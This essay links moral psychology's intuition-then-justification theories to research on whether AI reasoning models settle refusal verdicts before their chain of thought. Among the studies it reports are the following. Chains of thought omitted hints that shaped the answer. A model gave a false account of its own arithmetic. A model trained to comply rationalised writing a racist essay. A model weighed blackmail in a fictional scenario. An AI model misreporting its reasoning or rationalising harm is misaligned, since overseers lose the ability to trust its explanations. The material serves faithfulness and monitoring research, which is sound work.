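# Intuition-then-justification theories of human moral reasoning as models of how AI reasoning models deliberate

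## The question and the terms it needs

Intuition-then-justification theories belong to moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgments. They hold that people usually make these judgments quickly and without conscious steps, then think up supporting reasons afterwards. The best-known version is psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt compared someone who has to defend a moral judgment to a lawyer building a case, whereas older theories had pictured a judge looking for the truth.

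Some AI systems now write out reasons before they answer, too. Developers train a reasoning model, a kind of language model, to produce a chain of thought before its final answer. The chain of thought often looks like deliberation, with objections, replies and changes of direction. Yet in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used the internal state of four such models at the very start of the reasoning to predict whether each would refuse a request or comply with it. Their predictions were 76 to 88 percent accurate, depending on the model, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. This looks much like Haidt's lawyer. Whether it is the same thing depends on how a model produces text and on which part of the psychologists' account one has in mind.

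### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose parameters are set by training. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The sequence starts as the prompt, which is the user's request plus any instructions the developer has put before it. One run of the sequence through the network is called a forward pass. During the pass, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Software then picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and starts the next forward pass on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this procedure as $S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$, where $S_0$ is the prompt, $M$ is the model and $\oplus$ means "append".

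A reasoning model uses the same function to produce first a chain of thought and then a final answer, with a special marker between them. The tokens in the chain of thought are called reasoning tokens.

Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. Anything she worked out in her head and did not write down is gone. So the reasoning tokens are an input to everything that comes after them, and each one gives the model another pass to compute with. A verdict could still be in place before any of them exists. The network computes the same activations from the same prompt every time, so whatever the prompt alone is enough to produce is there again at each pass, though it never went up on the board. (In practice the software stores these activations to save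 time, which adds no information.)

Up to four kinds of training shape what the function does. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on examples of the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For reasoning models, the score often depends only on the final answer. Distillation trains a model on text written by another, usually larger, model.

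Pretraining text is full of people justifying their moral judgments, so a model learns how such justifications sound, whatever happens inside it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of one small model's activations, lists three other things training might have done: created a dedicated pathway for moral questions, shaped only the surface of moral text, or spread moral judgment over representations with no ethical vocabulary in them. The paper states that it does not claim any structural likeness to human moral cognition.

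### Four claims

"Intuition first, justification afterwards" combines several claims about the verdict. "Verdict" here means the moral judgment or the choice to refuse or comply, as distinct from the reasons given for it.

- The order claim: the verdict is settled before the reasoning begins.
- The no-effect claim: the reasoning seldom changes the verdict.
- The misreport claim: the reasons given are not what produced the verdict.
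- The purpose claim: reasoning serves to justify verdicts to others and not to find them.

Haidt mainly makes the order and no-effect claims. In his model, a quick intuition comes first, then the judgment, then the reasoning. He expects people to only rarely use private reasoning to override an initial judgment, mainly when the intuition is weak. The misreport claim goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments where people could not say what had influenced them. They argued that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than observing the cause by introspection. The purpose claim comes from *Why do humans reason?* (2011), in which Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments between people.

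Each of the four claims can be true without the others, although their proponents cite one another as allies and the claims are easy to treat as one theory.

Order can occur without no-effect, meaning that a model can have an answer before it writes any reasoning and the reasoning can still change that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five ordinary chat models that they had told to think step by step. One task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, recovered each model's eventual answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model switched its answer more than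 half the time.

No-effect without order is easiest to see in a person. For example, a juror with no view of the case lists the considerations on both sides, finds them inconclusive, and votes with the foreman.

A misreport does not need an early verdict either. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They selected chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then moved increasingly long portions of each into a prompt that had no hint. The share of hinted answers rose gradually with the length of the portion, usually with no jump at any single sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices about which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, which the paper calls "nudged reasoning". The written reasons did contribute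 to the answer, but they omitted the hint's influence on them. Conversely, a person who immediately recoils from a proposal and explains that she recoiled from it has an early verdict and gives a true report. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such reports can be accurate when the real influence is conspicuous and plausible, though they attribute the accuracy to the person's theory about what influenced her happening to be right.

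Mercier and Sperber's claim about the purpose of reasoning concerns function in the biologist's sense, the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted. They say that people can also arrive at a belief by reflecting on reasons for it, which they call "reasoning proper", just as feet can be best adapted to walking and still be used to run. Someone could instead hold that verdicts come first and that reasoning exists to catch the bad ones. That position accepts the claim about order but not the one about purpose, and it is close to the classical view that Mercier and Sperber reject.

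### Post hoc, unfaithful, confabulated, motivated

It is useful to distinguish four terms for defective reasoning that researchers studying models often use as near synonyms. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), for instance, defines post hoc reasoning as one of two sources of unfaithfulness.

Post hoc reasoning is reasoning produced after the verdict it supports is already settled. For example, Cox and colleagues asked whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. A model that associates Mbappé with football may have the answer as soon as it has processed the question. If it then writes that he is a footballer and that the phrase comes from football, its reasoning is post hoc, but it may still be true and may accurately describe where the answer came from.

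Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the written steps make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion rest on them and not on something else, and that no important cause be missing. They add a fourth condition, soundness, but concede that a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. Their standard case of unfaithfulness is an experiment by Turpin and colleagues on two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The experimenters put the correct option in the same position in every example in the prompt. The models often picked that position on the next question, but their explanations never mentioned the position.

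Measurements also show a difference between post hoc and unfaithful reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly when they already leaned strongly toward an answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely when they leaned weakly.

Confabulation means giving a false account of the causes of one's own choice without intending to deceive. The word comes from neurology. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with certain brain lesions who give coherent, confident and false explanations of their own behavior, and believe them. Barez and colleagues cite an example in a language model, from work by Lindsey and others, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two,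 running alongside a more ordinary calculation. When researchers asked how it had got the result, it described carrying digits from column to column. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for false premises about the world, such as a claim in a chain of thought that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A chain of thought can contain such an error without misstating why the model answered as it did.

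Motivated reasoning is selecting and weighing considerations so as to reach a favored conclusion. Ziva Kunda's review, *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), adds that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. If they can't, they may not reach that conclusion, so motivated reasoning can affect the verdict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced motivated reasoning in a small model. They used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, then put written principles in the prompt that called for the opposite. In one chain of thought, the model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help combat racism.

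That chain of thought could be entirely faithful. Howe and Carroll point out that the text may be a perfect record of the reasoning and still mislead, if the reasoning was slanted from the start. Suppose a man finds a wallet, wants to keep it, and writes in his diary each step by which he persuaded himself that the owner would not miss the money. His diary is accurate, so both he and the model would pass a check on whether the written steps produced the conclusion.

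### A late father's email account

Suppose a user writes that her father died last month. She needs to get into his email account to find his insurance papers, she knows the answers to most of his security questions, and she asks for help with the rest. A reasoning model writes the following chain of thought.

> The account was her father's, and he can't agree to this now. It may contain letters that he, or the people who wrote to him, would want kept private. But she is grieving, and the insurance papers may not be anywhere else. I can't check that she is who she says she is. The provider will have a procedure for relatives of someone who has died. So I shouldn't help her get past the security questions, but I can explain how to apply to the provider.

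The final answer declines to help with the security questions and explains the procedure. At least two quite different processes could have produced this paragraph.

In one, the verdict is fixed before the reasoning starts. A request that combines someone else's account with security questions resembles the break-in requests the model was trained to refuse. By the last token of the prompt, the activations already encode a refusal, and they continue to do so at every later forward pass. The model mentions the grief and the insurance papers because paragraphs of this kind usually include opposing considerations. If it had written three sentences about grief, it would have followed them with a longer rebuttal and still refused.

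In the other case, the activations at the end of the prompt don't favor either verdict, and the sentence about her identity is one of several the model could have written at that point. If it had written that heirs normally deal with a dead parent's papers, its later passes would have used that sentence as input, and it might well have ended up helping with the security questions. Instead, the doubt about her identity and the thought of the provider's procedure led it to a different verdict.

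The words are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell the two apart by reading them. Levy and colleagues make the general point that different computations can arrive at the same written state. Across many chains of thought, the text does carry a limited signal. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied cases where a model chose a hinted option without mentioning the hint, and asked whether it would have chosen that option anyway. A small monitoring model that read the whole chain of thought was worse at telling these cases apart than a probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning. On the related task of identifying answers that a hint had changed, the monitor did only about as well as a probe applied before the model had written anything.

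Four kinds of test go beyond reading the chain of thought. One is to train a probe to predict refusals from the activations at the end of many prompts, then apply it to the daughter's request. A confident prediction of refusal would favor the fixed process without proving it, because the reasoning could still decide a predictable outcome, just as a trial can decide a verdict that a court reporter predicted from the charge sheet. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that a probe at the end of the chain of thought may only be picking up what the text has just stated. In that paper's experiment, a probe three quarters of the way through the reasoning predicted the decision no better than a text-only baseline, scoring about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, the score jumped to 0.976.

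Resampling means cutting a chain of thought at some point and generating many continuations to see how much the outcome still varies. Ri and colleagues score each cut as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of continuations that end in refusal, and average the scores over several chains of thought. If 50 of 100 continuations of the email paragraph's first sentence end in refusal, the score for that cut is 1; if 97 do, it is about 0.12. A low score means that the outcome hardly varies from that point on. The remaining reasoning may still be needed to reach that outcome, just as a long sum has to be worked through even though it gives the same answer each time.

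Experimenters can also delete the reasoning and ask for the answer directly, which tests whether the refusal needed the reasoning, or replace it with a paragraph that argues for helping, which tests whether reasoning could override the refusal. Cox and colleagues did both and got different results, so it matters which change an experiment made. A replacement that doesn't change the answer is weak evidence if the new text is unlike what the model would write at that point. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or borrowed from another context had little effect on a model's decision to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario, whereas sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had a much larger effect.

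Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push it toward a chosen behavior. The vector is usually the average activation before one choice minus the average before the other. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) built one for the choice to use a software tool in *Therefore I am. I Think*. In their example, a user asks a model with a volume control but no music player to play "Baby Shark". The model explained that it could not play the song, but with the vector added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A vector from an unrelated task changed no decisions, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the activations. If the model in the email case were steered toward compliance in the same way, it might conclude that heirs have every right to a parent's papers. That would show that it can justify a decision imposed by steering,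 but not whether it was justifying a decision it had already made when it first answered the daughter.

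## Haidt's social intuitionist model and its critics

When Haidt published his model in 2001, most research on moral judgment followed Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who gave people dilemmas and graded the reasons they offered. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg thought people reasoned their way to a judgment, but Haidt thought they usually made the judgment first and then came up with reasons for it.

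Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Moral reasoning, for him, is the conscious, step-by-step processing of information about people to reach a judgment. He counts both as cognition, so he is not contrasting emotion with thought.

### Six links between two people

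Haidt draws his model as numbered arrows, most within one person and some running from one person to another. Suppose a friend tells Anna how badly Robert has treated her.

1. Intuitive judgment: Anna hears the story and feels at once that Robert behaved badly.
2. Post hoc reasoning: she looks for arguments to support the judgment she has already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts those arguments to someone else, whose judgment may change. Haidt thinks that arguments do this by triggering new intuitions in the listener, and seldom by logical force.
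4. Social persuasion: the bare fact that her friend condemns Robert pushes Anna toward condemning him too, with no argument needed.
5. Reasoned judgment: Anna argues her way to a conclusion that goes against her first intuition.
6. Private reflection: while thinking it over, she imagines the quarrel from Robert's side, and a new intuition appears that competes with the old one.

Haidt expects reasoned judgment and private reflection to be uncommon. Reasoned judgment usually requires a weak intuition and spare mental capacity. If the intuition is strong, a person may state the reasoned verdict while the intuitive one remains under the surface, which Haidt calls a "dual attitude". Private reflection is more likely when intuitions conflict. For example, abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She can go back and forth, building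 a case for each side, and stop when one of them feels right.

Haidt still expects reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection all to have real effects on verdicts, and reasoned persuasion is an ordinary part of moral life. If Robert is Anna's friend as well, the two women will trade arguments, each trying to make the other see his conduct differently. They will probably converge if at least one of them started without a strong feeling. If both started with strong and opposite feelings, the arguments may drive them further apart. Haidt therefore recommends talking to open-minded people as a way to judge better, because they can trigger intuitions that one would not have had alone. So his version of the no-effect claim applies only to people reasoning alone.

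### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt begins with evidence that people evaluate things quickly. Psychologists had found that people start evaluating words, faces and photographs as good or bad within a quarter of a second. People who see five seconds of a stranger's behavior form nearly the same impressions as people given more time. Since these impressions often include moral traits, Haidt infers that most moral judgment is automatic too.

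He then argues that when people do reason, they usually have a goal other than accuracy. People who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew shifted their opinions toward the partner's before the conversation began. Students with strong opinions on the death penalty accepted research that agreed with them and criticized research that didn't. Haidt grants that reasoning can be objective when someone has time, wants to be accurate and has no judgment to defend. He thinks interviews about imaginary dilemmas come close to these conditions, which would explain why Kohlberg saw so much reasoning.

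The third argument is that people take their justifications from a stock of norms supplied by their culture and mistake them for the causes of their judgments. Young children in Kohlberg's studies said an act was wrong because the person would get punished. But the psychologist Elliot Turiel found that young children call hitting wrong whether or not anyone punishes it, so they can't have been judging it by the punishment. Haidt concludes that children who cite punishment are offering a reason that sounds plausible, perhaps one they have heard from adults.

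Finally, skill at moral reasoning predicts moral conduct only weakly once researchers allow for intelligence, whereas a lack of moral emotion predicts terrible conduct. Psychopaths know the rules and don't care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, keep their knowledge of moral rules, lose most of their emotional responses, and make disastrous decisions in real life. This is the weakest of the four arguments for Haidt's purpose, because it concerns what people do more than what they judge. By his own account, the same patients could still solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. (Koenigs, Young and colleagues later found, in 2007, that such patients were unusually willing to endorse harming one person to save several, so emotion does seem to matter to some verdicts.)

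Haidt acknowledges that much of this evidence comes from outside the study of morality. He presents the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

### Reasoning that happened earlier

In the first published objection, *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, Pizarro and Bloom (2003) accept that moral intuitions are quick but argue that earlier reasoning can determine them in two ways. First, people can change how they appraise a situation, including by deliberately looking for new facts. A teacher's anger at a student who missed an exam turns into sympathy when the teacher learns of a death in the student's family. Second, people can control what they are exposed to. Students who chose to take a course on racism from an African American professor showed weaker automatic bias against African Americans afterward.

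Pizarro and Bloom also point to questions for which nobody has a gut reaction, such as how much to give to charity or whether to permit stem cell research. Someone who has thought hard about stem cells once may answer later questions about them instantly. Nearly all her judgments on the subject would then be automatic, but they would all depend on that one episode of reasoning. So reasoning can be as rare as Haidt believes and still matter a great deal.

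Haidt replied in *The emotional dog does learn new tricks* (2003), and his original model already described in some detail how intuitions develop. He attributes most of that development to practice and peers. Children in Orissa, India, for example, acquire a sense of purity by learning when to take off their shoes and who may enter which part of a temple, with little explicit teaching. His dispute with Pizarro and Bloom is therefore about how much reasoning contributes to training intuitions. Haidt has not changed his position much. When the psychologist Darcia Narvaez proposed treating reasoning and intuition as equal partners, he answered in *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010) that the partnership is far from equal, and that the evidence no longer justifies the hope of improving people's behavior by teaching them to reason. That may be right about the average person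 on an average day, but it doesn't answer the point about stem cells.

In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) cites experiments on stereotyping, which Haidt had used as an example of automatic judgment. In one, researchers exposed participants to words for positive or negative traits and then asked for their impression of a person. The words influenced the impressions, as Haidt would predict. But participants whom the researchers had motivated to be accurate resisted this influence, unless they also had to keep rehearsing a string of digits. Since only effortful processes compete with digit rehearsal, Fine concludes that effortful thinking had countered the words' influence before the judgment formed.

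Fine also argues that conscious values can become automatic. Monteith and Voils asked people of low prejudice to rate racist jokes. Those who had admitted to a gap between how they should respond to minorities and how they would respond liked the jokes more when distracted, while those who reported no gap disliked them equally either way. Fine suggests that the second group had once controlled their reactions by effort and no longer needed to, although they may never have had the reactions. A study by Gollwitzer and colleagues is better evidence because the experimenters supplied the reasoning. Participants who had just formed a plan not to judge certain groups by stereotype did not show the usual activation of the stereotype.

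Haidt could classify some of these results as reasoned judgment. Fine replies that Haidt predicted such overrides would be rare and would leave the old attitude in place, but she leaves open how often they happen in everyday life. Her evidence also concerns impressions of people, such as how hostile someone seems, more than judgments of acts.

### What could count against the model

Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff published a broader attack in 2004. Haidt replied in *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* that they had criticized a version of his theory that left out reasoning, development and any social influence beyond compliance. He is right about reasoning, which is included in the model's six links. He acknowledged two real disagreements, over how far moral reasoning extends and whether moral knowledge starts from innate intuitions or from learning and reasoning.

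Kasachkoff later objected that Haidt seems to have protected the theory from any possible refutation. Pizarro and Bloom had already noticed that the model allows almost every conceivable relation between reasoning, intuition and judgment. These criticisms seem correct, and the problem they identify is a drawback of the possum reply. Because the model includes all six links, it fits both a person who condemns on reflex and a person who reasons herself out of a prejudice. Only its claims about frequency can be refuted, and Haidt never quantified "rare".

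In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to test directly whether reflection can change moral judgments. In their first experiment, some participants answered trick questions with tempting but wrong answers before judging a set of moral dilemmas. Those who reflected more on the questions made more utilitarian judgments, meaning ones that favor the best overall outcome. The second experiment used Haidt's story of Julie and Mark, adult siblings who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and some had extra time to think before judging. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had the extra time.

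If people only defended their first reaction, the quality of the argument should not have mattered. Haidt could answer that this was reasoned persuasion, which he always allowed, because the experimenters supplied the argument. But on his account persuasion works by triggering new intuitions, and it is hard to see why a quick intuition would need the additional time. Still, the finding is an interaction between two factors in a single experiment, and such results are fragile. Reflection also does not always push people in the same direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

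In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) take a middle position that fits these results better than either extreme. They find the evidence for intuition strong, but note that people can give principled justifications for some judgments but not others, and change some judgments when asked to reason.

Most of Haidt's critics had defended reasoning, but the philosopher Peter Railton defended intuition in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). He draws on neuroscience that treats the affective system as a flexible learning system, whereas earlier writers had treated it as a set of fixed responses to triggers. An experienced nurse who feels that something is wrong with a patient may be responding to a great deal of evidence that she could not list. If moral intuitions work the same way, a verdict that precedes its reasons may still be responsive to reasons.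 Greene (2017) replied that some intuitions may only reflect the computational limits of that kind of learning, and *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* adds that philosophers should not trust an intuition merely because it has a sophisticated origin. Neither reply refutes the main point, that whether a verdict comes before its reasons does not determine whether it is sound. Haidt would agree, since he describes how people judge and does not recommend that they judge that way.

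### Disgust from an irrelevant source

If feelings drive moral judgments, then a feeling from an irrelevant source should affect them. Haidt cited early evidence that it does, including an experiment that used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word. Other researchers then induced disgust with bad smells, dirty rooms and bitter drinks, and several reported that disgusted people condemned wrongdoing more harshly.

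Later analyses have found little evidence that incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015), Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found a very small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. It fell to about zero after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The original bitter-drink experiment tested 57 people. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined eleven repetitions of it, with 1,137 participants in total, and found no reliable effect.

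None of these experiments manipulated disgust at the act itself, so it may still contribute to condemning the act, and other emotions may behave differently. Fine describes a study in which people angered by a film of a beating judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly, unless they expected to explain their judgments. But disgust from an unrelated source had looked like the cleanest way to show that feeling causes verdicts, so the case for that part of Haidt's theory is now weaker than it seemed in 2001. His claim that the verdict comes before the reasoning is unaffected, because a quick verdict need not be emotional.

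### The six links in a single response

In the earlier example of the daughter who asks a reasoning model to help her into her late father's email account, the best candidate for an intuition is the model's activations at the last token of her prompt, from which a probe can sometimes predict the verdict. Haidt's definition also requires a feeling and an appearance in consciousness, and a successful probe is evidence of neither. The part of his definition that carries over to the model is a leaning toward one verdict before any reasoning begins.

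Haidt's table of the two systems describes intuition as dependent on the brain and body that house it, and reasoning as something that "can be transported to any rule following organism or machine". Yet language models fit the intuitive column rather well, because they process information in parallel and match patterns. They have no separate reasoning system. The same network produces both the initial leaning and every reasoning token, so a chain of thought resembles a long run of quick reactions to a growing text.

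With that caution, most of the links have some counterpart in a reasoning model. The intuitive judgment link would correspond to the early leaning's influence on the final answer. Post hoc reasoning would correspond to a chain of thought whose considerations the leaning had selected. The timing differs, though. Anna has already made her judgment when she starts looking for arguments, and she may not look for any unless someone challenges her. A reasoning model writes its reasons before it has stated a verdict, whether or not the user wants them.

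In an AI model, reasoned judgment would be a chain of thought that overrides the model's initial leaning through argument. Private reflection would be a chain of thought in which a new consideration, such as the daughter's position as an heir, shifts the activations toward the other verdict. Haidt describes private reflection as an inner dialogue that needs no partner, and this is the part of his diagram that most resembles a network reading back its own words.

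The two links between people in Haidt's theory apply least well to a single AI response. Social persuasion applies in part, because a user can sway the answer by mentioning what she or her friends think. Reasoned persuasion can run from the model's explanation to the user, but she can't object until the response is over. Haidt thinks reasoning has most of its influence when people exchange reasons, so his theory predicts that it will have the least influence within a single response. Several models arguing with one another, or one long conversation with a user, would match the whole theory better.

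Reasoning models also lack emotion, or at least an early leaning can be explained without it. This matters less for the claim that intuition comes first than for the claim that reasoning is post hoc. Haidt attributes people's one-sided search for arguments to their desire to stay on good terms with friends and protect their view of themselves. Without such motives, it is not obvious why a model that leans toward refusal would use the next two hundred tokens to defend that leaning. If the chain of thought does argue for one side like a lawyer, the cause must lie elsewhere, presumably in training.

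Pizarro and Bloom's objection also applies here because of training. A model may lean toward refusing the daughter because, during reinforcement learning, it reasoned to a refusal on thousands of similar requests and those responses scored higher. Its leaning would then be like the instant opinion on stem cells, and detecting it with a probe would not show whether reasoning had helped form it.

Haidt proposed tests for people that transfer quite easily. Interfering with someone's reasoning should spoil her justifications and leave her judgments alone. He also lists signs of post hoc reasoning, among them bringing in tangential concerns and sticking to a judgment when the facts of the case change a lot. (Another sign, a long pause between the verdict and the first real reason, has no clear equivalent in a system that reasons before it answers.)

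The case for applying Haidt's model to a reasoning model gains support if the model's leaning at the end of the prompt predicts its verdict, if steering that leaning changes the verdict, and if deleting or scrambling the chain of thought usually doesn't. Reasoning should rarely reverse the leaning, and mostly when the leaning was weak. To avoid Kasachkoff's complaint, researchers should say before the test how many reversals would be too many. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but if reasoning reversed a third of the strong leanings, reversals would not be rare.

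The stated reasons can be tested in the same way. In the email case, one reason the model gave for refusing was that it could not check who the user was. The experimenter could add a message from the email provider confirming that she is the daughter and that her father had named her to inherit the account. If the model still refuses and now objects that his correspondents deserve privacy, it is behaving like Haidt's interviewees. If it agrees to help, and if its verdicts across many such cases change with the facts it cites as reasons, then the early leaning was at most a first guess and the comparison to a lawyer does not fit.

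## Whether a model's verdict is settled before it reasons

The claim that the verdict comes before the reasoning is easier to test on a reasoning model than on a person. The model's reasoning starts at a known token, where an experimenter can read the activations, stop the model and make it answer, or rerun it many times from the same point. Most work on verdicts uses requests that a model might refuse. A refusal is not quite a moral judgment, but it usually involves one, and researchers have collected thousands of suitable requests.

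### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The models have 7 to 20 billion parameters. Each answered 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which only sound harmful. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

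Each of the four probes used only the activations from the model's last layer at the first reasoning token to predict whether the response would end in refusal. The usual score for such a probe is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen response that ended in refusal as more likely to be a refusal than a randomly chosen one that ended in compliance. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The four probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95, so even the worst ranked only about one such pair in six in the wrong order.

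To check whether the first token reveals the verdict, as "Sorry" would, the researchers trained a second classifier on the token itself, without the activations. It scored between 0.50 and 0.60, so the first token is almost useless for predicting the verdict. Because this classifier wasn't given the request, the test can't show whether the probe detected a verdict or only the kind of request that the model tends to refuse.

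Twenty more probes, spaced evenly through the request, predicted poorly until near its end, where their accuracy rose sharply. The activations of refusing and complying responses are far apart at the first reasoning token, move closer together through the middle of the chain of thought, and separate again at the end. Five further models had the same dip. The dip is weak evidence against the idea that a model carries a finished verdict through its whole chain of thought, which might be expected to keep the gap wide. The evidence is weak because the measure divides the distance between the two groups by the spread within each, so the gap can shrink just because chains of thought on different subjects naturally spread out in the middle.

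### What the later reasoning does to the outcome

A verdict can be accurately predicted before the reasoning starts and still depend heavily on that reasoning. Ri and colleagues therefore sampled eight chains of thought per request, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. They scored each cut by the measure introduced earlier, $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals, and called it continuation variance. It is 1 for an even split, 0.19 when $q$ is 0.95, and 0 when all the answers agree. If a fair coin decided each of the eight answers, the average would be 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. In all four models the average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the chain of thought, and it kept falling.

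An average score below 0.2 could mean that nearly every cut leads to the same verdict about 95 percent of the time, or that the verdict is completely fixed at four-fifths of the cuts and still very uncertain at most of the others. The models also seem to have answered straight from the truncated text, as they did in the paper's related test of different reasoning lengths. If so, a low score shows that the model would give the same answer every time if it stopped now, but the remaining four-fifths of its reasoning might still have changed that answer. For questions with a correct answer, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) similarly separates the chance that a model would be right if it stopped now from the chance that it will be right in the end.

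Sentence-level analysis partly fills the gap. Ri and colleagues collected four chains of thought for each of 500 requests and had three large language models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither way. In the email example, "But she is grieving" would count as a switch toward compliance. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains contained at least one such switch, depending on the model tested. The researchers then sampled 100 final answers from the text just before each switch and 100 from the text just after it. Between 71 and 92 percent of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers. In about three-quarters of switches, at least 95 of the 100 answers sampled before the switch already agreed.

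This is the best evidence that a chain of thought can look like deliberation when the outcome is already settled. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction of the text 87 to 98 percent of the time. So when a sentence in favor of compliance had such an effect, it usually made compliance more likely, as a reason should.

The same researchers also sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 with it turned off. The majority verdict was the same for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where the verdict changed, three of the models tended to comply more without reasoning, with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

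A model's answer with reasoning turned off may be poor evidence of the verdict it would start from when it reasons. In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning off, it spoke at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23 percent with reasoning on. A model that has to answer without its usual reasoning may be in a different mode altogether.

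### Different chains of thought, opposite verdicts

If a verdict is settled before the reasoning begins, it should not depend on which chain of thought the model writes. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, revised 2026) tested this on 1,946 clearly harmful and borderline requests, plus another 500 borderline ones added for this analysis. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five final answers per chain. A grader scored each answer from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance. For each request, the researchers compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the standard deviation among the five answers that shared a chain of thought.

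| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers to a request | Average standard deviation, answers sharing a chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the spread of answers in every model, but averaging the spread within each chain exaggerates the effect. If 24 of 25 answers refuse and one complies by chance, the standard deviation of all 25 is 0.20. When the answers are grouped by chain, the standard deviation is 0.40 in the group of five that includes the odd answer and zero in the other four groups, for an average of 0.08. The spread falls by more than half even though the chains made no difference. The halving in the two distilled models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but the fall of more than nine-tenths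 in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to explain this way.

The strongest evidence comes from requests where the answers within each chain of thought all agreed but the chains disagreed with one another, for example when three chains always led to refusal and two always led to compliance. If each answer were an independent coin toss, all five answers to a chain would agree one time in 16, and this would happen in all five chains for about one request in a million. Yamaguchi and colleagues had at least 32 such requests for each of the two models they went on to study, which shows that the verdict on those requests depended on the chain of thought.

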